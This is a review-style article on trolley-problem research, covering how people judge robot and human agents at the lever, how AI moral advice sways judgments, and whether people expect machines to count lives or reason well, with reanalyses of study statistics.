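# Trust in machine decisions in the trolley problem, and whether people expect machines to choose rationally

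## What is the lever choice, and what would it mean to trust a machine with it too much?

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Philosophers have argued over cases like this since the late 1960s, and psychologists have used them since about 2001 to study how people make moral judgments. In some more recent experiments a robot stands at the lever, and in others a chatbot advises the person who does. Both kinds of experiment stem from a worry that people will hand moral choices to machines, or take moral answers from them, more readily than they should.

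### Two cases with the same numbers

The trolley problem comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, an essay by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). Foot describes the driver of a runaway tram whose only choice is which of two tracks to take. Five workmen are on the first and a single workman is on the second, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. She compares the driver with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The mob holds five hostages, so the choice is again between one life and five. Foot thought most of us would tell the driver to steer towards the one man but would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

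Foot explained the difference by distinguishing a negative duty not to injure people from a positive duty to help them. The negative duty is usually stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would be injuring one man to help others, which is much harder to justify.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in 1976 and changed who steers the trolley. *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*, a set of lecture notes on that paper, quotes the case of Frank, a passenger who can turn the trolley after its driver has died of shock. As a passenger, Frank lets five people die if he does nothing, but kills one if he turns the trolley. Thomson argued that Foot's principle would forbid Frank to turn it, although anyone who lets the driver turn it will surely let Frank do so too. Nine years later,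 in *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the passenger with a bystander walking past the switch. This version, the switch case, is the one people now usually tell.

The footbridge case also goes back to Thomson's 1976 paper, as Lillehammer recounts in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*. There is no side track, and the only way to save the five is to push a very large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it. One person dies and five live, as in the switch case, but the man's death is now the means of saving the others, and someone has to physically push him.

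Most people answer the two cases differently. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest set of answers, from 70,000 visitors to a public website. Averaged over countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, and the share was higher for the switch case in every country. The visitors chose to take part, and roughly a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages are less reliable than the ordering. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a separate study by Bago and colleagues, which found the same ordering in all 45 countries it covered.

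Philosophers split more sharply. In a 2020 survey, 63% of respondents to PhilPeople's *Trolley problem* question accepted or leaned towards switching, and 13% towards not switching. On the *Footbridge* question, only 22% favoured pushing, while 56% favoured not pushing.

Saving the larger number is the utilitarian choice. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences, counting everyone's good equally. On the bare facts of these stories, it recommends both pulling the lever and pushing the man. The deontological choice keeps to a rule or duty, here the duty not to kill, even if more people die as a result. One well-known reason for it comes from Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. This objection is clearly strong against pushing the man off the footbridge but weaker against pulling the lever, since the bystander's plan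 would work just as well if the side track were empty.

The labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" describe answers and are a poor guide to what the person answering believes. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* follows the usual practice of classifying a teenager's judgment as utilitarian if they called the sacrifice morally acceptable and deontological if they called it unacceptable. But many people who would pull the lever refuse to push the man, while a strict utilitarian would do both. Thomson was not a utilitarian, yet she at first thought the bystander may turn the trolley. Lillehammer records that she later rejected this view.

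### Three things to expect of a machine

Suppose a robot is standing at the lever. An onlooker may predict that it will pull the lever, perhaps because she assumes its programmers designed it to minimize deaths. She may also think that it ought not to, because no machine should kill anyone on its own initiative. Without contradicting herself, she may also believe that pulling the lever is the best answer to the dilemma and that a human in the robot's place should do it. Her prediction, her view of the robot's duty and her opinion of the best answer can all differ, so an experiment that measures only one of them doesn't reveal the other two.

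People call a machine rational to mean either that it calculates without panicking or that it arrives at the right answer, and the two are easy to confuse. Foot used the word more narrowly. Where someone must injure either one person or many, "there seems only one rational course of action", but where helping some means injuring others, Foot thought the right choice was open to dispute. A control system already driving the trolley faces the first kind of choice, while a robot standing beside the track, like Thomson's bystander, faces the second, where the larger number does not settle the question as quickly.

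Small changes in wording can also shift the results. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people asked what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash may answer differently from people asked which car they would want to ride in.

### Trust, reliance and too much of either

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose among AI advisers, distinguishes trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. In experiments, researchers usually measure trust by asking participants to rate how far they believe they can depend on the adviser. They measure reliance by observing whether participants' judgments or actions move towards the advice.

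People's trust in a machine is only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's scores on a standard trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation. Squaring that figure gives about 0.18, so differences in trust accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in following. This is partly because people also rely on machines to save time, lighten their workload or avoid a risk, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, and they can do so without thinking well of the machine.

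Over-trust is trust in a machine, or reliance on it, beyond what its record or reasons justify. One cause is automation bias, a term psychologists who study cockpits and control rooms use for the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. An operator may then follow a faulty instruction, or miss a fault because no alarm went off. Deference, which is more specific to morals, means adopting another's moral answer because they gave it, not because of any reasons they gave with it. Someone can defer knowingly and with good cause, for instance to a friend whose judgment has proved better than their own, but deference without good cause is over-trust.

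Over-trust is easy to measure when a task has a right answer. A doctor who accepts software's misreading of a scan has relied on it too much, and one who overrules a correct reading has relied on it too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. Most research on reliance concerns tasks with right answers, according to *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who take personal questions to chatbots.

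This method fails for the trolley problem because people dispute whether the dilemma has a best answer. If a participant pushes the man because a chatbot recommended it, a utilitarian scorer will record that she accepted correct advice and a deontological scorer that she accepted incorrect advice, and the experiment gives no ground for preferring either scorer. Using the majority view as the answer key would not help much, because in the footbridge case the public in Awad's sample divides almost evenly while philosophers lean heavily one way. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, repeats a warning that measures of reliance without a benchmark do not support conclusions about whether people rely too much.

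### Three tests that need no right answer

Researchers can test for over-trust without knowing the right answer to the trolley problem, because over-trust is defined in terms of the machine's record and reasons. Three tests check whether people rely on the machine's advice more than its record and reasons could justify.

One way to tell whether people trust a machine too much is to see whether its advice moves them even when it carries no information. Advice carries information when the adviser is more likely to give it if it is right than if it is wrong. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, came close to testing advice that carries none. They used replies that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, when it argued for or against sacrificing one person depending on how the question was worded. Participants read one of these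 replies, in some conditions with the argument removed, and then judged the footbridge case. Among those who read a bare recommendation from ChatGPT, 77% judged it right to push if the advice was to sacrifice the one person, compared with 23% if the advice was against it.

The chatbot's arguments cannot explain a gap that size, since participants read none, and the chatbot had no settled view to pass on. It is less clear that the participants were foolish to follow the advice. Each saw a single reply and could not know that the same system had also given the opposite advice. People ordinarily take the word of an adviser who seems competent. A stricter test would tell participants beforehand that the advice was arbitrary and check whether it still changed their judgments. The result alone also doesn't show an effect specific to machines, because Krügel and colleagues found about the same shift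 when they attributed the advice to an unnamed moral adviser.

A researcher can also check whether people notice that the advice changed their answers. Random assignment makes the two groups alike before they read anything, so without advice about the same share of each would have approved of pushing. If 77 of 100 people approve after one recommendation and 23 of 100 after the other, the advice must have changed the answers of roughly 54 or more of those 200 people. If all 200 are then asked whether the advice changed their answer and 20 say yes, roughly 34 or more others are either wrong about themselves or not admitting it.

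That "or" is a weakness, because people may be embarrassed to admit they followed a chatbot on a matter of life and death. We also can't tell from the arithmetic which individuals were mistaken. And people often don't know where their opinions came from, even the good ones, so unnoticed influence isn't necessarily bad. But it does count against the reassuring idea that people knowingly weigh the machine's advice and could set it aside whenever they chose, because someone who doesn't know the advice moved them has no reason to correct for it.

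The remaining test is whether people adopt an answer they would reject on their own, which requires a comparison with answers given without advice. Researchers can ask the same people before and after the advice, which shows who changed their answer. But people like to stay consistent with what they have already said, so this method probably understates the effect. Using a separate group that receives no advice avoids this problem but shows only the net shift in answers.

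Every participant in Krügel and colleagues' study read advice of some kind, so the figures cannot show how much each recommendation changed opinion. If, without advice, half of the participants would have approved of pushing, the advice shifted opinion by 27 points in each direction. If only 30% would have approved, the advice to push raised approval by 47 points and the advice against it lowered approval by 7. Taking the approval rate without advice from another study is risky, because acceptance of pushing varies a good deal between countries and, according to evidence that Awad and colleagues cite, has risen over recent decades.

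Even with a proper comparison group, a person who reverses their answer after getting advice may not be deferring to the adviser. They may have heard a good argument and changed their mind, which most of us would call learning. The reversal looks like deference when the adviser gave no reasons, or when the person returns to their old answer once the adviser has gone.

### The machine at the lever and the machine as adviser

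All three tests suit a machine that gives advice. The person still decides whether to pull the lever, so the researcher can see whether the advice changes their answer. When the machine makes the decision itself, the participant usually just judges what it should do or how much blame it deserves afterwards, and may have no earlier answer of their own that the machine could change.

Over-trust in a machine that acts would have to show up elsewhere, for instance in people's willingness to let it control the lever without asking how it decides, or in their approval of a killing simply because a machine did it. The second kind of evidence is hard to interpret. In some studies people blame a human more for sacrificing one person than for letting several die, and Bonnefon and colleagues report that this pattern disappears or even reverses when a machine makes the choice. This could mean that people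 trust the machine's judgment, but it could equally mean that they think a machine has different duties from a person, or that they expect it only to count lives.

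## Do people expect a machine to pull the lever?

Most people think a robot at the lever should save the larger number, and most think the same of a human. Whether they hold the robot to a stricter standard is much less certain. Nearly all experiments with a robot at the lever measure how people judge it, not what they predict it will do. Researchers ask whether the robot may divert the trolley, whether it should, whether its decision was wrong and how much blame it deserves. Evidence on prediction comes mainly from studies of machines that give advice. Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expect these machines to be more utilitarian.

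### A repairman and a robot in a coal mine

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare how people judge a human and a robot deciding whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Its mine-train dilemma moves the switch case into a coal mine. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering, and if it stays on its track it will crash into a massive wall and kill them all. Switching the train onto a side rail would slow it down and save the four, but it would kill a single miner working there in a headset that protects him from the noise of a power tool. Someone inspecting the rail control system notices the danger and has to decide whether to switch the train. All participants read the same story, except that the decision-maker is a repairman for some and an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" for the others.

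In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) describe the procedure, which they copied closely for a study in Japan. The story pauses before the decision, and participants say whether it is morally permissible for the repairman or the robot to switch the train. The story then reveals what the agent did, and participants use a slider to rate the agent's blame from none to the most possible. Because the permissibility question comes first, their answer to it can't depend on what the agent did.

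In the first experiment, with 157 participants, 65% of those who read about the repairman said he was permitted to switch the train, and 78% of those who read about the robot said it was. If people judged the two alike, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 8 times in 100 (p = .08). Researchers usually require fewer than 5 in 100 to call a difference significant.

The answers about wrongness differed far more. When the repairman diverted the train, 49% of participants called his decision morally wrong, compared with 13% for the robot. When the agent let the train run on, 15% thought the repairman had done wrong, compared with 30% for the robot. Participants also blamed the repairman considerably more for acting than for refraining, while they blamed the robot almost as much for refraining as for acting. Malle and colleagues concluded that people expect a robot, more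 strongly than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many.

That was a fair reading of the figures, but the sample was small. A second experiment with 159 people brought the total to 316, and dividing either experiment by agent and by decision leaves about 40 people in each group. The 13% who thought the robot was wrong to act were therefore about five people. The figures for the repairman also don't quite match. If 65% of people permit him to switch the train, about 35% should call it wrong when he does, but 49% did. With 40 people the margin of error is around 15 points, so chance could explain the mismatch. The act may also have looked worse once he had done it.

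### The gap in permission

The gap in permission was the weakest of the original results, and it shrank when Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed 127 of the 157 answers. The share of people who called the switch permissible stayed at 65% for the human but fell to 73.5% for the robot, and the p-value rose to .36. Since the human figure did not change, the 30 missing answers probably all came from the robot group. Komatsu and colleagues generally leave out people who reject the premise, for instance by writing that the agent is "just a robot" or that its designers are to blame. If those are the missing 30, the percentages imply that about 26 of them had called the switch permissible. Some of the people who seemed to permit the robot to pull the lever may therefore not have thought a robot could do wrong.

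In the Japanese study, 503 participants considered the mine-train dilemma, and a significantly larger share permitted the robot to switch the train (64.7%) than permitted the repairman to do so (54.8%). A second experiment, run in Japan and the United States at the same time, used a harder case in which the agent could stop the train only by opening a chute, which would drop a load onto the tracks and send a worker down with it to his death. Japanese participants were again more likely to permit the robot to act than the human (50.6% and 39.7%), but American participants were not (54.8% and 56.8%).

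Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, put the mine-train dilemma to 1,002 American adults in August 2025. They split the participants into four groups of about 250. One group judged the repairman and another judged the robot, and in both groups 71.1% said the agent was permitted to divert the train.

A 13-point gap in 2015 and no gap in 2026 look like a contradiction, but a rough calculation shows that they needn't be. The margin of error for a difference between two percentages is

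1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes. For 2015, assuming the 157 participants were split into groups of 78 and 79, this gives

1.96 × √( 0.65 × 0.35/78 + 0.78 × 0.22/79 ) ≈ 0.14.

The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about −1 to +27 points, where a plus means more licence for the robot. For 2026, with 250 people in each group, the margin is

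1.96 × √( 2 × 0.711 × 0.289/250 ) ≈ 0.08,

so the interval runs from −8 to +8. The two intervals overlap between −1 and +8, and a true gap of 5 points would fit both studies.

Overlap alone is a loose test, but a direct comparison also shows no clear difference between the two gaps, which differ by 13 points with a margin of about 16. When each study is weighted by its precision, the combined gap is about 3 points, give or take 7. Americans may well allow a robot slightly more than a human, but by much less than the original 13 points. The table shows the results, with intervals calculated in the same way.

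| Study | Case and country | Human may act | Robot may act | Gap and rough 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues | Mine train, US | 65% | 78% | +13 (−1 to +27) |
| Komatsu and colleagues | Mine train, Japan | 54.8% | 64.7% | +10 (+1 to +19) |
| Komatsu and colleagues | Chute, Japan | 39.7% | 50.6% | +11 (+4 to +18) |
| Komatsu and colleagues | Chute, US | 56.8% | 54.8% | −2 (−12 to +8) |
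| Chen and Xie | Mine train, US | 71.1% | 71.1% | 0 (−8 to +8) |

Komatsu and colleagues had predicted a gap in Japan and none in the United States. People in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for life, which earlier research had linked to a greater reluctance to sacrifice anyone, and a robot has no such relationships to protect. The results of the chute experiment matched the prediction, but the Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37, so age or student life, rather than culture, could explain part of the difference.

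Another explanation for the lack of a gap among Americans is that the mine-train dilemma is too easy. Chen and Xie cite Kneer and Viehoff's argument that judgments of humans and machines are unlikely to differ in a standard dilemma where most people favour saving the larger number. This seems plausible for the mine train, where 71% of people approved of doing so. It is less convincing for the chute, where American opinion was almost evenly split and there was still no gap.

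We might expect people to judge humans and machines differently in the footbridge case, because they are much more reluctant to let a human push someone than pull the lever. Chu and Liu (2023) compared the two kinds of dilemma in *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas*. Chen and Xie's summary of this line of research is that people expect much the same of humans and robots when the death is a side effect. When the victim's death is the means of saving the others, more people think a robot should make the sacrifice than think a human should.

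Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite pattern in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes the third of their three experiments, which used both the switch and footbridge cases. In the switch case, participants judged an AI's decision to act less permissible than a human's and more deserving of blame. In the footbridge case, the type of agent made no difference. Ratings of how moral or how wrong the act was didn't depend on the agent in either case. Unlike the mine-train studies, this experiment described the agent as an AI, which participants may not have pictured as a repair robot. That could explain why they didn't prefer the machine, but it hardly explains why they judged the human more favorably in the switch case.

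The original team has since published a much larger set of replications, *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (Malle and colleagues, 2025). According to Chen and Xie, its thirteen studies found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in dilemmas like the switch case. These studies are now the strongest evidence against separate norms for robots, which the same team first proposed, at least for permission in the switch case. Bonnefon, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*, counts over 20 studies in this paper and a companion paper on euthanasia, and takes them to show how much work a satisfying theory of these judgments will need.

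### Wrong, or only to blame

The large differences in wrongness disappeared sooner. Malle and Scheutz ran three experiments for *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), with 633, 941 and 423 participants, and found no significant human-robot asymmetry in wrongness in any of them. In the third, 18% of people thought a mechanical-looking robot was wrong to act and 24% thought it was wrong to refrain. For the human, the figures were 25% and 20%. These differences are in the same direction as in 2015, but they are much smaller and could easily be due to chance.

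The finding about blame has held up better, though not quite in its original form. The 2016 experiments added drawings to see what sort of machine people had in mind. Some participants saw a boxy mechanical robot and others a humanoid one, with the same text. Another group read about an "Artificial Intelligence" that watched the mine through surveillance cameras. In the first experiment, people blamed the human much more for acting than for refraining, and the mechanical robot slightly more for refraining than for acting. They blamed the humanoid robot and the AI in much the same way as the human.

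The second experiment, the largest of the three, did not reproduce this. People blamed every kind of agent more for acting than for not acting. In the third, which used a chute instead of a switch, the asymmetry appeared again for the mechanical robot, but the evidence was borderline, with conventional two-sided p-values of about .06 for participants who read only text and .08 for those who also saw a picture.

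The asymmetry in the first experiment also depended on wording. It appeared when the text described switching the train onto the side rail, but not when it described directing the train "toward the single miner". Chen and Xie describe the choice the second way. If their participants read it in those terms, the wording may have helped to hide a difference, although Malle and Scheutz tested its effect on blame and wrongness, not on permission.

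The blame scores show where people treat the human and the robot differently.

| Study | Human acts | Human refrains | Robot acts | Robot refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment (switch, US, mechanical robot) | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment (chute, US, mechanical robot) | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, first experiment (switch, Japan) | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
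| Komatsu and colleagues, second experiment (chute, Japan and US) | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In the 2016 figures, the robot gets much less blame than a human for acting. In the 2021 figures, the two get about the same blame for acting, and the robot gets more for refraining. Some of this change probably comes from how the researchers handled participants who refused to treat a machine as something one can blame. Between a quarter and a third of participants in the 2016 experiments refused, and many of them set the blame slider to zero. Komatsu and colleagues removed such participants before comparing the scores. This raises the robot's average blame after either decision, which closes the gap for acting and opens one for refraining.

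Only in the 2016 rows does the robot get more blame for refraining than for acting, so the claim that people condemn a robot more for standing by than for killing has not held up. There is better evidence that people blame a robot more than a human for standing by. Komatsu and colleagues cite a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants in which blame for humans and robots differed only when the agent refrained. The asymmetry averaged about a quarter of a standard deviation, conventionally a small effect. Chen and Xie report the same pattern from the thirteen studies of 2025.

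In the chute experiment, the difference in blame between the robot and the human was not significant among American participants alone. The gap was clearer among participants from both countries who had said the agent was permitted to act and then learned that it had not acted. They blamed the robot about 17 points more than the human.

People blame a robot more than a human for failing to act even where they apply the same norm to both, so the extra blame doesn't show that they require a robot to save the larger number and merely allow a human to. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that it comes from a lack of sympathy for the robot. People can imagine themselves in the repairman's place, unable to bring themselves to kill a man, so they find his inaction easier to excuse. They can't imagine themselves in a robot's place as readily.

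Blame is also a poor guide to trust. In the 2016 experiments, participants rated how far they would trust the agent as a workmate, how comfortable they would feel relying on it in a dangerous task, how intelligent it seemed and how well its co-workers would like it. Malle and Scheutz averaged the four answers, so the score is broader than trust alone. People rated the human above every machine, whatever the agent had decided. In the third experiment, the human scored 4.9 on a seven-point scale and the machines between 4.1 and 4.3. In the first experiment, agents that diverted the train scored higher than agents that did not. This was true of the human too, although people blamed him more when he did.

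### The engineers behind the robot

Chen and Xie asked every participant both whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it, and some people answered the two questions differently. Of the 333 people who called it impermissible, 89 (27%) said the agent should do it anyway. Some of them may have felt that killing the one miner was still wrong even when it was the best thing to do. Another 43 people thought the agent was permitted to divert the train but should not.

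Slightly more people thought the robot should divert the train (78.7%) than thought the repairman should (73.1%), but the gap of about 6 points was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to +13 points, so people may still think the robot has a modestly stronger duty to divert the train.

Chen and Xie found a bigger difference when they told their other two groups that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, a detail most readers could have assumed. One group judged the robot, and the other judged the engineers for programming it to divert the train. The share who considered the action permissible fell to 61.8% for the programmed robot and 62.9% for the engineers. The share who thought the robot should divert the train fell further, from 78.7% when the engineers weren't mentioned to 68.3% when they were, and 65.3% thought the engineers should program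 it that way.

Individually, some of these comparisons are close to the threshold for significance. The fall in permission has a p-value of .029 for the programmed robot and .053 for the engineers. On the question of duty, neither group differs significantly from the repairman. But the two groups gave similar answers, and pooling them strengthens the evidence for the fall in permission. Permission is about 62% where the text mentions engineers and 71% where it doesn't, a difference of roughly three standard errors.

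Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a sacrifice as a tragic exception but object to engineers making it a standing rule for every future case. Or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all, whatever it decides. Participants wrote down their reasons, and a language model sorted these into themes. The objection that a robot should not make life-or-death decisions was the main theme for 7.6% of those who judged the plain robot, 12.4% of those who judged the programmed one, and 5.6% of those who judged the engineers. This objection might therefore explain part of the fall for the programmed robot, but it does not explain the fall for the engineers, where the worry about a standing rule fits better. The analysis of themes was exploratory, and a difference of 5 points is about a dozen people.

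The experiment also had no group in which the repairman was following company instructions, so it is hard to tell whether programming caused the drop or whether people would react the same way to any decision an absent manager had made in advance.

Whatever its cause, the result bears on whether people over-trust a machine that acts. If people approved of the robot's choice because they trusted its judgment, a reminder that engineers had shaped that judgment should lower approval only among those who had not been thinking about it. About 9 people in 100 seem to have overlooked the engineers' role in this way. Most of the others approved either way, and people permitted the plain robot's action no more often than the repairman's. The figures give no sign that people approve of a killing simply because a machine did it.

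### What people still ask of the robot

The original difference between what people permit a human and a robot to do has not held up for the switch case in the United States, though it has appeared twice in Japan, at about 10 points. The evidence on duty is thinner and suggests that people demand at most modestly more of the robot, or perhaps a larger amount when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. The original difference in wrongness has not reappeared in any later mine experiment that tested for it. Blame is the only judgment on which both Americans and Japanese still treat the robot differently, and the result that has held up is that the robot gets extra blame for doing nothing.

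It also doesn't follow that people want a machine to save the larger number whenever it can. In the mine dilemma, saving more people always requires acting, so a preference for saving more people is hard to distinguish from a preference for acting. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, removed the option of doing nothing by making a rescuer choose between one innocent victim of an accident and two people who had caused it. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it rescued the innocent person than when it rescued the two at fault.

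Kneer and Viehoff, whose work Chen and Xie summarize, found something similar when they asked how scarce resources should be shared. People were more likely to say that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than to say this of a human. In both settings, people wanted the machine to consider more than the totals.

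## Do people think a machine reasons better, or only that it counts lives?

Someone who predicts that a robot will pull the lever may think the robot has weighed everything that matters and found the best answer, or may think it can only compare five lives with one and would pull the lever whatever the reasons against doing so.

The evidence better fits the view that people think a machine only counts lives. People are more surprised when an AI advises against a sacrifice than when a human does, so they expect the AI to favour saving the larger number. But they trust the AI less than a human who gives the same advice, and when they agree with the AI, they tend to think it was right by luck.

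### The same advice from a human and an AI

Most of this evidence comes from *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), which reports four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. An artificial moral adviser is an AI system that recommends what to do in a moral problem. In the first study, 1,008 participants read two dilemmas and said what the person in each story should do. After each dilemma, they read a recommendation. Half were told that it came from a human expert and half that it came from an AI.

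The wording was the same for both. Advisers who favoured the sacrifice appealed to the greater good, and advisers who opposed it said that killing is just wrong, even when it has good consequences. Participants then rated the adviser's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale.

Some of the dilemmas resembled the switch case, such as one in which someone can redirect poisonous gas away from six hospital patients and into a room where it will kill one soldier. Others resembled the footbridge case, such as one in which a man must smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing everyone hiding in a cellar. About 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice in the switch-like dilemmas and 18% opposed it. In the footbridge-like dilemmas, 42% favoured it and 46% opposed it.

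Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones. They were also less willing to trust an AI on other issues, and they would blame someone more for following its advice. Trust ratings for the AI still tended to be above the midpoint of the scale, but there was no sign in the study that people think a machine has better moral judgment than a human expert.

Participants trusted utilitarian advisers more in the switch-like dilemmas, and advisers who opposed killing more in the footbridge-like ones. Much of this difference arose because people trust advisers who share their opinion. When Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, participants in both kinds of dilemma placed slightly more trust in the advisers who opposed killing, whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

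If people saw saving more people as a sign of good reasoning, we might expect the utilitarian advisers to have gained trust instead. This argument is only suggestive, because trust ratings also reflect judgments of character. In earlier experiments, people placed less trust in those who would push the man off the footbridge than in those who would not, perhaps because someone willing to push seems less committed to other people. A participant could think an adviser perfectly logical and still not trust it. Myers and Everett did not ask participants how well the advisers reasoned.

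*Innocence over utilitarianism* cites a 2021 study by Starr and colleagues that seems to point the other way. People rated a robot adviser as more trustworthy and reliable when it recommended the utilitarian option in a variant of the trolley dilemma. The results may not conflict, because Myers and Everett also found that utilitarian advice raised trust in the switch-like cases, where most people favour the sacrifice anyway, before accounting for whether people agreed with the advice.

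### Surprise and good luck

The second study, with 1,030 participants, kept the footbridge-like dilemmas and replaced the others with dilemmas about helping. In one, a man with some savings must choose between a charity that saves the lives of children abroad and a guide dog for a child at his son's school. The charity is the utilitarian choice because it does more good, but only 22% of participants leaned towards the utilitarian side in the helping dilemmas.

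Participants also rated how surprised they were by the advice. Utilitarian advice surprised them less when it came from an AI than from a human, while advice against the utilitarian choice surprised them more when it came from an AI. This pattern was statistically significant (p < .001). It may have been stronger for advice about killing than for advice about charity, but that difference was just short of significant (p = .052).

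This is the best evidence that people expect machines to favour the larger number. However, it only compares expectations of machines with expectations of humans, and doesn't show that people are confident about what any particular machine will recommend. The measure is also indirect, because participants reported their surprise only after reading the advice.

People may react less strongly to a machine that recommends killing because they expect it to. After accounting for participants' agreement with the advice, they trusted a human who recommended killing less than one who opposed it, and this difference was smaller for AI advisers. Perhaps people learn less about a machine from advice they expected, whereas a person who recommends smothering a baby may reveal something new about himself.

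Myers and Everett suggest that people may be averse to machines making moral decisions partly because they expect machines to be consistently utilitarian. This is plausible, but the studies don't test it directly, and it probably isn't the only reason. Participants also trusted an AI that opposed the sacrifice less than a human who opposed it. If their only worry were that machines are utilitarian, the AI's refusal to recommend killing should have reassured them.

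However, they may have taken the refusal for a fluke, and there is some evidence that people think this way. In both studies, agreeing with a human adviser once made participants expect to agree again on a different moral problem, while agreeing with an AI raised that expectation much less. Someone who believed that machines reason optimally about morals should have treated a good answer as typical.

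### Picking out the machine

In the remaining two studies, Myers and Everett asked people to pick out the machine from a set of unnamed advisers. In Study 3a, 189 participants read the crying-baby dilemma and two variations on it. In one variation, the man would smother the baby with a pillow instead of his hand, which the researchers considered morally irrelevant. In the other, a hundred people were hiding in the cellar instead of five, which the researchers considered relevant.

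Three advisers commented on every version, and all of them opposed killing the baby in the original. One changed its answer when there were a hundred people to save. Another, the erratic one, kept its answer in that version but changed it in the version with the pillow. The third opposed the killing in every version. Participants rated how far they trusted each adviser, and only then learned that at least one was based on AI.

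Participants trusted the erratic adviser least and thought it was the most likely to be the AI. They most trusted the adviser who always refused, and thought it the most human. Myers and Everett had predicted both results for the adviser who responded only to the numbers.

The erratic adviser and the one who responded to the numbers each recommended the killing exactly once, so being more utilitarian can't be why participants picked the erratic one as the machine. They seem to have thought a machine was more likely to be swayed by an irrelevant detail, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that machines reason optimally.

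Myers and Everett point out two weaknesses in their study. Most participants still thought it wrong to kill the baby to save a hundred people, so the adviser that changed its answer when a hundred lives were at stake may not have seemed sensible to them. No adviser was utilitarian throughout, so anyone who imagines AI that way had no matching adviser to pick.

Study 3b, with 377 participants, dealt with both problems. In its dilemma, an armed man has planted explosives in a small company and will cancel the explosion if an employee called James kills a random colleague. The irrelevant change replaced James with a woman called Julie, while the relevant one raised the number of people James could save from five to about a thousand. Myers and Everett also added an adviser who recommended the killing in every version.

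| Adviser | James could save 5 | Julie could save 5 | James could save about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utilitarian | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Never utilitarian | Do not kill | Do not kill | Do not kill |
| Responds to the numbers | Do not kill | Do not kill | Kill |
| Erratic | Do not kill | Kill | Do not kill |

This time 48.5% of participants picked the always-utilitarian adviser as the likeliest AI, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. The never-utilitarian adviser was the most popular choice for the human, at 38.2%. So when people can choose either, they seem more inclined to see AI as utilitarian than as erratic. However, the two studies used different dilemmas, and slightly more than half of the participants in 3b picked some other adviser as the likeliest AI.

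The trust ratings are evidence against reading the 48.5% as a sign that people think a machine will find the best answer. Participants trusted the never-utilitarian adviser most and, on average, agreed with it most. They therefore tended to guess that the machine was an adviser whose answers they thought worse than the supposed human's. They gave the trust ratings before anyone mentioned AI, so a dislike of machines can't explain the ranking.

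In both studies, participants picked another adviser as the AI more often than the one who responded only to the numbers. Someone who thinks killing is wrong to save five people but right to save a thousand would say that adviser reasoned best. A utilitarian would disagree, because a perfect utilitarian would recommend the killing in all three versions. A utilitarian participant who picked the always-utilitarian adviser as the AI could therefore have meant it as a compliment.

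Another version of the story could help show whether people think the AI reasons well about consequences or only counts lives. Suppose James knows that the armed man made the same offer at another company and set off the bomb anyway. An adviser that reasoned well about consequences would then hesitate to recommend the killing, while one that only compared five lives with one would still recommend it. If people still expected the AI to say "kill", they would be thinking of a machine that does little more than count lives.

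### When people want more than a count

People may also expect a machine to count lives without wanting it to. *Innocence over utilitarianism* opens with an example from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot rescues a detective from a sinking car and leaves a twelve-year-old to drown because the child is less likely to survive. The detective understands how the robot chose, and he distrusts robots because of it.

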